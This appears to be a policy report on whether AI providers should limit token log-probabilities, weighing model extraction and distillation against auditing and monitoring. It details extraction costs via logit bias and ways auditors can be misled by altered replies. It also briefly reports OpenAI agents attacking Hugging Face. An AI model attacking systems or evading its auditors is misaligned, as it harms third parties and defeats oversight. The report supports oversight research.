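
A provider can limit the token probabilities it returns by shortening the list, rounding the values, adding noise or combining each answer's probabilities into one score. Shorter lists have the best evidence. A few logprobs per token are enough for most hallucination checks, and they don't let outsiders recover a model's last layer unless the API also offers logit bias, the setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. It is harder to find a level of rounding or noise that hurts extractors more than monitors. US agencies now recommend altering the text itself for suspected distillers, which could mislead honest auditors who are wrongly suspected.

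The table compares the five options. The rows for rounding and noise assume that the provider still returns the full list.

| What the API returns | Monitoring that still works | Monitoring that suffers | Extraction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen token's probability | Confidence thresholds, average and lowest logprob | Entropy, gap between the top two tokens | Low without logit bias |
| Top 5 or 20 tokens | Most hallucination checks, tracking of model changes | Exact entropy, estimates of rare behaviour | Low for the last layer without logit bias, some help to copiers |
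| Rounded values | Confidence thresholds | Tracking of small changes, and either confident answers or rare behaviour | Falls only if the rounding is coarse |
| Values with noise | Averages over long answers | Checks on a single token | Falls if the noise is strong, but copiers lose little |
| One score per answer | Ranking answers for review | Finding the error within an answer | Very low |

### Shorter lists

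In Pawar and colleagues' tests, cutting GPT-4.1-mini's list from five tokens to one weakened hallucination detection on some tasks but not on others. Carlini and colleagues measured how similar cuts affected an extractor who can use logit bias. With the top five logprobs, the extractor needed an average of 0.25 requests per logit. With only the top one, it needed one request per logit, and the recovered logits were much less accurate. With no logprobs, the best method needed 3.7 requests per logit and still recovered each one to about 18 bits of precision, or one part in 260,000. That is about 15 times as many requests as with the top five, but a rival company could afford them.

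All of their attacks on commercial APIs needed logit bias, so restricting that setting protects a provider much more than shortening the list does. The researchers warn that other settings, such as temperature, could also leak logits over many requests. Customers can no longer change the temperature on Anthropic's newest models or GPT-6 Astra.

Neither team measured both the harm to monitoring and the added difficulty of extraction on the same model, so a provider can't use their figures to work out how much monitoring it would give up for a given amount of protection.

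Short lists also make it harder to recover the exact wording of a hidden prompt, and they give anyone copying the model a distorted picture of its probabilities. For overseers, they mainly make rare behaviour harder to estimate, unless the API also returns logprobs for text the overseers supply. OpenAI removed that option in 2023 when, according to Carlini and colleagues, it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returns the customer's own text along with the reply.

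### Rounding

How much rounding hurts a monitor depends on what the provider rounds. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest percentage point, a company that accepts answers with a probability above 90% will hardly notice. But 99.6% and 99.9% both become 100%, and a one-in-a-million probability of some behaviour becomes 0.

Rounding logprobs to the nearest 0.1 is much better for monitoring rare behaviour, because it changes a token's probability by at most about 5% of its value. It is worse for confident answers, since everything above about 95% becomes 100%. It can also hide small updates to a model. If the probability of "Canberra" falls from 67% to 65%, its logprob rounds to −0.4 both times. Keeping two significant figures of each logprob would preserve most of this detail, but it would give an extractor more information.

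Some models already round their logits. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, use the 16-bit format that Zhang and colleagues identified. Rounding logits before softmax interferes less with monitoring than rounding the final logprobs. When all but two tokens have negligible probability, the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9% if its logit is 7 higher than the other's, and about 99.6% if it is 5.5 higher. Rounding the logits to multiples of 0.125 barely changes either figure.

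Mild rounding doesn't stop extraction. Carlini and colleagues ran their LLaMA and Pythia models in a finer 16-bit format, with steps of about 0.016 for logits between 16 and 32, and still counted the hidden dimensions to within one. Limited precision did hide 11 very faint dimensions of GPT-2 Small, which the researchers found only when they reran the model in 64-bit precision. The GPT-3.5 models they attacked probably used 32-bit logits, so the attack's success there doesn't show whether GPT-4o's coarser logits would have stopped it.

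### Noise

Adding enough random noise to the logits would stop an extractor from distinguishing real directions in a model's outputs from error. Carlini and colleagues describe their experiments with noise as preliminary, and they give no figures for how noise affects a hallucination detector.

A rough calculation shows how much noise a monitor could tolerate. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the detector starts with an AUROC of 0.695, the average for the best probability-based method in Pawar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4. If the noise in the score is half as wide as the curves, AUROC falls to about 0.68. If the noise is as wide as the curves, AUROC falls to about 0.64, slightly below the 0.647 of the best text-only method, so the probabilities would no longer give the monitor an advantage.

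Noise in individual token probabilities matters less when a monitor averages over a long answer. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging over 25 tokens reduces it to a fifth, but a detector that reads only the first token gets no reduction.

If the noise changes with every request, an extractor can also reduce it by averaging. Repeating each request 100 times would cut the noise to a tenth, but raise the estimated cost of recovering GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's last layer from $2,000 to $200,000. A monitor that checks each live answer once cannot average. A provider could prevent averaging by always adding the same noise to the same prompt. This would suit overseers who track model changes, because a fixed request would return nearly the same values until the model changed.

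Adding noise to the probabilities or rounding them probably wouldn't hinder distillation much, because the random errors would mostly cancel out over millions of examples, as they do when someone trains a copy of a model on its sampled text.

### Defences that keep the values exact

Carlini and colleagues also considered defences that would leave probabilities accurate. A provider could add a nonlinear layer near the output so that the logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional space, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this would add more than 10 billion weights. Padding the last layer with false dimensions would add far fewer. These dimensions are too faint to change the model's predictions noticeably, so the probabilities would remain almost as useful to monitors. However, padding hides only the model's width.

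A provider could also cap the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt. The cap would have to be unrelated to the hidden dimension, or it would reveal it. The provider would also have to keep a shared record of requests from all its customers, since an extractor could otherwise spread them over many accounts. The researchers consider such a record a serious privacy risk. Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that spreading requests is a realistic tactic.

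Providers could instead try to detect extraction from the pattern of requests. The researchers note that attackers have often defeated similar detectors in other areas of machine learning.

### One score per answer

Returning the top 20 probabilities for each token of a 200-token answer gives an overseer 4,000 probabilities. A provider could reduce these to one or a few numbers, such as the average logprob. It could also compute the exact entropy from the full distribution, which an overseer can't do with only the top 20.

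Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection tests are the best evidence that summaries can be enough. Their detectors improved when given only eight numbers for each reply, such as the mean logprob, and didn't need a list of probabilities. The study didn't test what an extractor could learn from those numbers. They would probably reveal very little about a long reply, but the mean logprob of a one-token reply is that token's exact logprob.

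A provider could also return summary scores for hidden reasoning, because an average reveals almost nothing about the wording. But averages over the whole trace were poorly calibrated in Li and colleagues' tests, so the provider would need a better summary.

The main weakness is that the provider chooses the score. Agnimo and colleagues found that a detector's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another, so a score that works for short customer questions may be useless for document summaries. An average can also hide a single low-probability date in a long answer. Overseers who receive only the score have to ask the provider to change it, because they lack the individual logprobs they would need to try another formula.

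### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI already sells a narrow kind of probability through its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and is for "questions with bounded answers" (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). OpenAI released the API in beta on 6 October 2026, according to Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), and made it generally available on 22 October.

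A developer sends OpenAI's Decisions API a question and text, images or structured data. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes three types of answer. A "predicate" is the probability that a stated condition is true, a "choice" is one of the developer's options, and a "score" rates the content against a set of ordered levels. When Willison submitted a picture with the file name "two-pelicans" and asked whether it contained any mammals, the API returned a single probability of 0.0. Softmax never gives exactly 0, so the value was probably rounded.

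This probability is GPT-6 Luna's assessment of the content, not a measure of how confident another model was when it wrote it. Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and an overseer asks the Decisions API whether the answer is correct. The API might return 2%, and it would do so whether Astra had given "Sydney" a probability of 51% or 99%, because it receives only Astra's text. Even if Luna itself had written the answer, the API would return a second assessment, not the token probabilities from which Luna generated the answer.

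A separate judgement from Luna might catch a mistake that Astra makes with complete confidence, which Astra's own logprobs would not reveal. It also works on models that return no logprobs. But it fails when Luna has the same misconception, and it can't show how close Astra came to giving a dangerous answer or whether OpenAI has changed Astra since an audit.

Companies already use the API for oversight. In OpenAI's announcement, an engineer at the software company Datadog says the API helps score the risk of AI agents' commands before they run. Box, which stores business documents, sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. OpenAI chose which customers' accounts to include.

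Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, ran an outside test of six similar services on 100 logs of an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had labelled each log by whether it contained an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's service separated the failures from the successes best. With a suitable threshold, it caught at least 80% of the known failures, and at least 80% of the logs it flagged were real failures. Husain and Saha warn against relying on the default threshold of 50%. A model that gave every failure 40% and every success 10% would separate them perfectly, but the default threshold would catch no failures. The test's 100 logs from one kind of business are too few to show how well the API would work elsewhere.

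The price is $0.10 per million input tokens with no charge for output, so checking a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. The API reveals much less about Luna than a list of token probabilities would. A rival could train a competing classifier on the scores, but they contain none of the wording or reasoning needed to train a model that writes text.

### Changing the text to spoil copies

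A provider can also alter its model's text to make it less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposed the best-known method. At each position, the method changes the next-token probabilities to favour tokens that are likely under the original model but would harm a student model trained on them. The provider doesn't have the copier's model, so it estimates the harm with a stand-in student.

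Javaheri and colleagues used this method to degrade text in their reinforcement-learning experiment. The three strengths they tried cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and only the strongest still did much harm to the student after reinforcement learning. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

Other methods change the text after the model has written it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that student models trained on rewritten reasoning scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. That is close to the score from random guessing. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after reinforcement learning, so this result may not hold after such training either.

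Researchers are also trying to make the changes less noticeable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats detectability as a drawback and changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning to keep it coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should be judged on both the teacher's accuracy and whether its reasoning remains fluent and usable. These goals make sense for customers, but they would make it harder for an auditor to notice that a provider had altered the replies.

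### What a wrongly flagged auditor would measure

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the user.

Some of the warning signs in the advisory also fit auditors. The advisory tells companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for requests on the scale of a large business. An academic who opens an account to run a large test suite, or a government tester with one week to examine a model, could look similar.

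The altered replies would distort the audit. In the toy model from the first section, the wrong cities have a combined probability of 33%. Suppose the provider suspects the auditor and raises the logit for "Sydney" by 0.3. The probability of a wrong answer rises to 39%. The auditor would report this higher error rate, although the rate for ordinary users is still 33%. An auditor who tracks the model over time might also conclude that the provider had updated it. If the provider banned the auditor instead, the auditor would know and could appeal.

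Distillers may be better than auditors at spotting the changes. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". An auditor who doesn't expect altered replies has no reason to run such checks.

Hsiao reports that, as a safeguard, the company alters replies only when it is highly confident that a request is malicious. This reduces mistakes, but detectors of rare behaviour can still flag many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 distillers and 999 honest customers. Verified accounts could protect known auditors, but not researchers who test a model without the provider's knowledge.

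An auditor could check for altered replies by sending the same prompts from another, unconnected account, although distillers also spread their requests over many accounts. With text alone, the auditor would need several hundred replies from each account to distinguish a 33% error rate from a 39% one. With exact logprobs, one request from each might be enough, because "Canberra" would have a logprob of −0.41 on one account and −0.49 on the other. This works only if the API returns the probabilities it used to choose the text.

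## Can exact probabilities be limited to vetted overseers?

A provider could withhold exact token probabilities from the public and still give them to chosen auditors under contract. Several proposals recommend something like this, and there is no technical obstacle. If a provider doesn't trust an auditor with exact probabilities, secure hardware could run the audit and release only the result. However, a 2025 prototype that did this with a small model ran at about 48 times the usual cost. The bigger obstacle is that providers mostly decide who counts as an auditor.

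### What outside evaluators receive now

The review of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives an unusually full record of what one company shared. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conducted the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. By the end of the visits, which totaled six days, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, did much of the analysis.

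The reasoning traces were more than customers ever see. But the team could not query the research model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could study what the agents did, but couldn't rerun the model to estimate how often it would repeat that behavior. Token probabilities would have helped only if OpenAI had recorded them during the incident, so an auditor who wants them for investigations has to ask the provider to log them in advance.

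OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had over 100. METR states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

Pre-release tests have different limits. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with scores and known vulnerabilities. Leaked details of a classifier could help an attacker get past it, while leaked token probabilities would mostly help a rival company. Providers have therefore already trusted some evaluators with information that is arguably more dangerous than token probabilities.

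Most evaluators get much less access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators usually use the provider's own API, sometimes with higher limits, free credits or custom fine-tuning, but otherwise with access close to what customers have. If a provider drops logprobs from its public API, evaluators will probably lose them too unless they negotiate an exception.

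### Four proposals for deeper access

"Structured access" lets outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated what kinds of access outside researchers need. They count token probabilities and logits as part of sampling access, along with control over how the software picks each token, and put fine-tuning in a separate category. On this view, probabilities are a basic research tool and belong in a research API that offers more than the public one.

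Casper and colleagues think rigorous audits need more than token probabilities. They propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model, including of its activations, but can't copy its weights. They warn that keeping the weights on the developer's servers may not protect them, because an outsider can use the products of weights and activations to reconstruct the weights. Logits are such products. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and get a ruling on the objection.

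Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also point to financial auditing, where contracts, training and conflict-of-interest rules discourage leaks. They argue that auditors may be a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly recruit.

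Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. Level 1 gives evaluators text, including the model's reasoning. Level 2 adds logprobs, fine-tuning, control over sampling and the responses of safety classifiers. Level 3 adds full logits, activations and gradients. This division roughly fits the evidence on extraction, because a few logprobs per token reveal far less about the last layer than the full list does. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

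Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Access to token probabilities doesn't put an audit at any particular level, since an auditor could have every logit and still not know whether the company was showing them the right model. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes, with automated monitoring of the API to detect changes. Tracking logprobs could cheaply do part of this monitoring.

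| Proposal | Where token probabilities fit | Main protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Part of sampling from the model | A controlled research interface |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box, less than a rigorous audit needs | Weights stay on the developer's servers, on-site work, legal duties |
| Charnock and colleagues | Logprobs at Level 2, full logits at Level 3 | Temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements |
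| Brundage and colleagues | One of dozens of possible kinds of access | On-site review by part of the audit team under strict confidentiality |

These protections have worked in finance, nuclear inspection and other industries. The proposals rely on those precedents instead of experiments, so whether the protections would stop someone from extracting a model is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Vetted accounts

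The simplest version is an ordinary API account with logprobs switched on. The provider checks who the auditor is, signs a contract with them that forbids extraction and distillation, and enables the feature for that account alone. Charnock and colleagues list standard controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the job requires, and logs of everything the auditor does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends time limits and includes a matrix for weighing each kind of access against its security risks.

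Bucknall and colleagues consider logprobs one of the easier kinds of access to grant. They acknowledge that an evaluator could use logprobs to find a model's hidden dimension, but think a comprehensive legal agreement could plausibly address that risk. They are less sure that extraction can be detected automatically from the pattern of requests.

Limiting how much the auditor's account can be used would provide protection even if the auditor broke the contract. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026, so an account limited to 100,000 replies would supply at most about 0.6% as many. Recovering a model's last layer requires more full probability lists than the model has hidden dimensions, so 1,000 lists would be far too few for a model with 8,192 dimensions, such as LLaMA 65B.

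That allowance is also small for an auditor. Each full list covers one token, so a single 1,000-token reply would use it up. The auditor could request full lists only for the few tokens that decide an outcome, and the top 5 or 20 probabilities for the rest. The contract would also have to forbid auditors from pooling their data, because nine such accounts together would have more lists than the model's hidden dimension.

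Vetted accounts have other weaknesses. Someone could steal the auditor's password or the stored probabilities, and a contract offers little protection against a thief abroad. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Each agreement also takes staff time at the provider, which is manageable for twenty auditors but not for thousands of businesses that want logprobs to check their chatbots' answers. A provider would need something closer to automatic approval for those businesses, based on a customer's identity and history.

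### How an attested audit works

Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment could let an auditor use exact probabilities without seeing them. It isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit design that uses this hardware.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
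2. The secure hardware starts up from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies the image and the key.
3. The provider and the auditor check this statement. The provider then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The hardware runs the tests on the model and produces one overall result, such as a percentage of correct answers.
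5. The chip signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. The record goes into a public log.

The provider can later run the same model for customers inside secure hardware. The hardware does not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit record, and each reply comes with a signed statement of which model produced it. This would be much stronger evidence that customers are getting the audited model than a test of logprobs could provide.

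The test code could read the full list of probabilities for every token, including those of one-in-a-billion events, while the auditor received only the final estimate. Schnabl and colleagues didn't test this use, but their design allows it. Limiting the output to a single result would also make extracting the model's weights impractical. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 131 million weights, or about 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Even test code written to leak those weights would need about 200 million audits.

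This protection covers the audit but not the service that customers use afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues note that someone could still extract information about the model by prompting it, so a provider that returned full probabilities from secure hardware would face the same risk as before.

### A working prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's secure hardware with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic replies. The table compares the prototype with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU).

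| | Secure hardware, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| General knowledge questions correct | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

An audit that generated a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days on the prototype, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without the security features.

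Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, because the secure hardware itself only roughly doubles the price. Some GPUs have a secure mode, and the researchers expect that a finished system using it could cut the overhead to about five times. When they wrote the paper, however, this mode didn't work across several GPUs, so the design was not ready for frontier models, which are too large for a single GPU.

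An auditor who tests a compressed model also can't be sure that the results apply to the original, because the hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored lower on general knowledge partly because the test code couldn't interpret some of its replies. Without those replies, it scored 57.4%. Reading the probability of each answer option would avoid this problem, and an auditor could do that here without the provider revealing any probabilities.

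Anyone who relies on the signed record has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware, such as observing side effects of its calculations. An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people could choose which record to believe. But this increases the risk to the provider, because a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model.

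### Keeping the auditor's tests private

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which evaluators and providers each need information that the other wants to keep secret. Evaluators need probabilities that could reveal details of the model. Providers need to know that evaluators aren't extracting the model, and the obvious way to check is to log every request, which reveals the test questions to them.

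A provider that has the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs. Bucknall and colleagues also note that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognized the conditions of an official emissions test. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

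Many proposals for secure audits protect only the provider. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow used by OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. A researcher submits questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher gets only the answers. The owner therefore sees what the researcher is looking for. An earlier trial of secure hardware addressed the evaluator's privacy, but it handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

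Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove mathematically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model's weights. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two main proposals for using them in audits assume that the provider can see the whole audit. Schnabl and colleagues report that the proofs are also orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

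One argument for letting the provider watch is that it could then help the auditors. After one early audit, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that losing this help is a real drawback of secrecy, but think that giving evaluators more access and information could replace much of it.

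Secrecy also suits fixed tests better than exploratory ones. A fixed test with a numerical result can run unseen inside secure hardware. A tester who is exploring a model looks at each strange reply before deciding what to ask next, which is impossible if the design releases only one result. Casper and colleagues discuss a partial solution, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. But the mock model may lack the behaviour they are looking for.

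### Checking the provider's own measurements

The provider could also do most of the testing while the auditor checks a small part of it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out how much checking is enough.

Suppose a provider claims that its model answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly, when the true figure is 69%. An auditor working alone would have to grade roughly 10,000 answers to detect the difference. In the simplest version of the method, the auditor picks 10,000 questions and the provider reports whether the model got each one right. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim, then regrades a few hundred answers at random. To reach an average of 70%, the provider must misreport roughly one answer in 100. If the auditor regrades 300, the chance of missing every misreported answer is about 5%.

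More generally, the number of answers the auditor must grade to detect a gap of size *g* grows in proportion to 1/*g* instead of 1/*g*². Couteau and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

The method could reduce how many probabilities a provider has to reveal. The paper covers properties such as calibration, which usually can't be checked without the model's confidence in each answer. With spot checks, the auditor might need exact probabilities for 300 answers instead of 10,000. Rare behaviour is harder to check, because detecting a gap of 1 in 100,000 would still take around 300,000 checks.

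The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The provider must not change the model during the audit, and the auditor must be able to query that same model. The questions must be a random sample that the provider hasn't seen, which is hard to guarantee with real data. When software generates the questions, both sides can base them on a number that neither controls, such as a lottery result, but then the audit measures performance on artificial questions.

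The auditor and provider may also disagree honestly about whether a reply is harmful. Twice the average disagreement must be subtracted from the gap the auditor wants to detect. If that gap is 10 percentage points and the two sides disagree about 3% of replies, only 4 points remain. At 5% disagreement, none remain, and detection is no longer guaranteed.

### What the law requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring providers to give evaluators access. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary because providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can take enforcement action, including requesting access to models, from 2 August 2026, according to the same overview.

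Companies that sign the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code leaves unclear what this means in practice, which could be best practice among providers, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to their three levels of access, with text-only access as the minimum and logprobs at the state of the art. On their reading, the Code is more specific about reasoning traces. For monitoring after release, signatories must give external evaluators access to these traces and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

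The Code defines best practice by what providers generally accept, so an evaluator can't easily use it to demand logprobs. Charnock and colleagues' example of a company sharing them is OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI's newest reasoning models return none to ordinary customers. If all providers stopped sharing logprobs, evaluators would find it harder to argue that best practice includes them.

According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can also avoid external evaluation by showing either that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption gives providers little reason to help increase the number of qualified evaluators.

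US state laws on frontier AI do less for outside evaluators. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also centred on published safety plans and incident reports, not access for outsiders.

### Who chooses the overseers

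Voluntary access leaves evaluators in a weak position. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a provider that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to work with them. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, even if they refuse payment. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR says that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and knew the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions but says these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

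Brundage and colleagues recommend that paid auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a separate body would oversee them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the US.

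Accreditation would settle who is qualified, but an accredited auditor would still need a provider's consent unless the law required access. The EU's AI Act avoids the need for consent by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect resistance from providers, who would give up some control. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly recommends that someone independent run the programme that gives researchers access.

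An independent gatekeeper would probably admit people whom a provider would refuse, such as the provider's critics. It would also make mistakes, and the provider would suffer most of the harm if an approved researcher leaked something. The gatekeeper would therefore need the power to cut off access and impose penalties, and a way to hear the provider's objections.

### Researchers whom nobody approves

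Many academics and small non-profit groups would not get through vetting, or would wait months for a decision. If only vetted overseers could get exact probabilities, these academics and groups would be left with text, open-weight models and whatever logprobs remain in public APIs. The restriction would also make approved auditors' findings harder to check, because nobody without approval could repeat the measurements.

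Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for people who test models in good faith and follow established practices. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) calls for standard reports of flaws in AI systems and agreed rules of engagement for the researchers who find them. These measures would protect a researcher from a ban or a lawsuit, but they wouldn't give anyone probabilities that the API doesn't return.

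Approving tests instead of people might help more. A graduate student with no reputation could submit test code to run in secure hardware and receive one number, with a signed record that others could verify. The provider would take little risk because so little information would leave the hardware. Someone would still have to review the code, and an independent body would be better suited to this than the provider, which could reject tests that might embarrass it.

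Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum. At one end, a few evaluators work inside companies and have extensive access, and at the other, a large number of more independent outsiders have limited access. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between the two groups could grow, and argues that closing it should be a top priority for safety researchers outside the companies. For people without approval, the gap has already widened with GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models, which don't support the best text-only test for silent updates.
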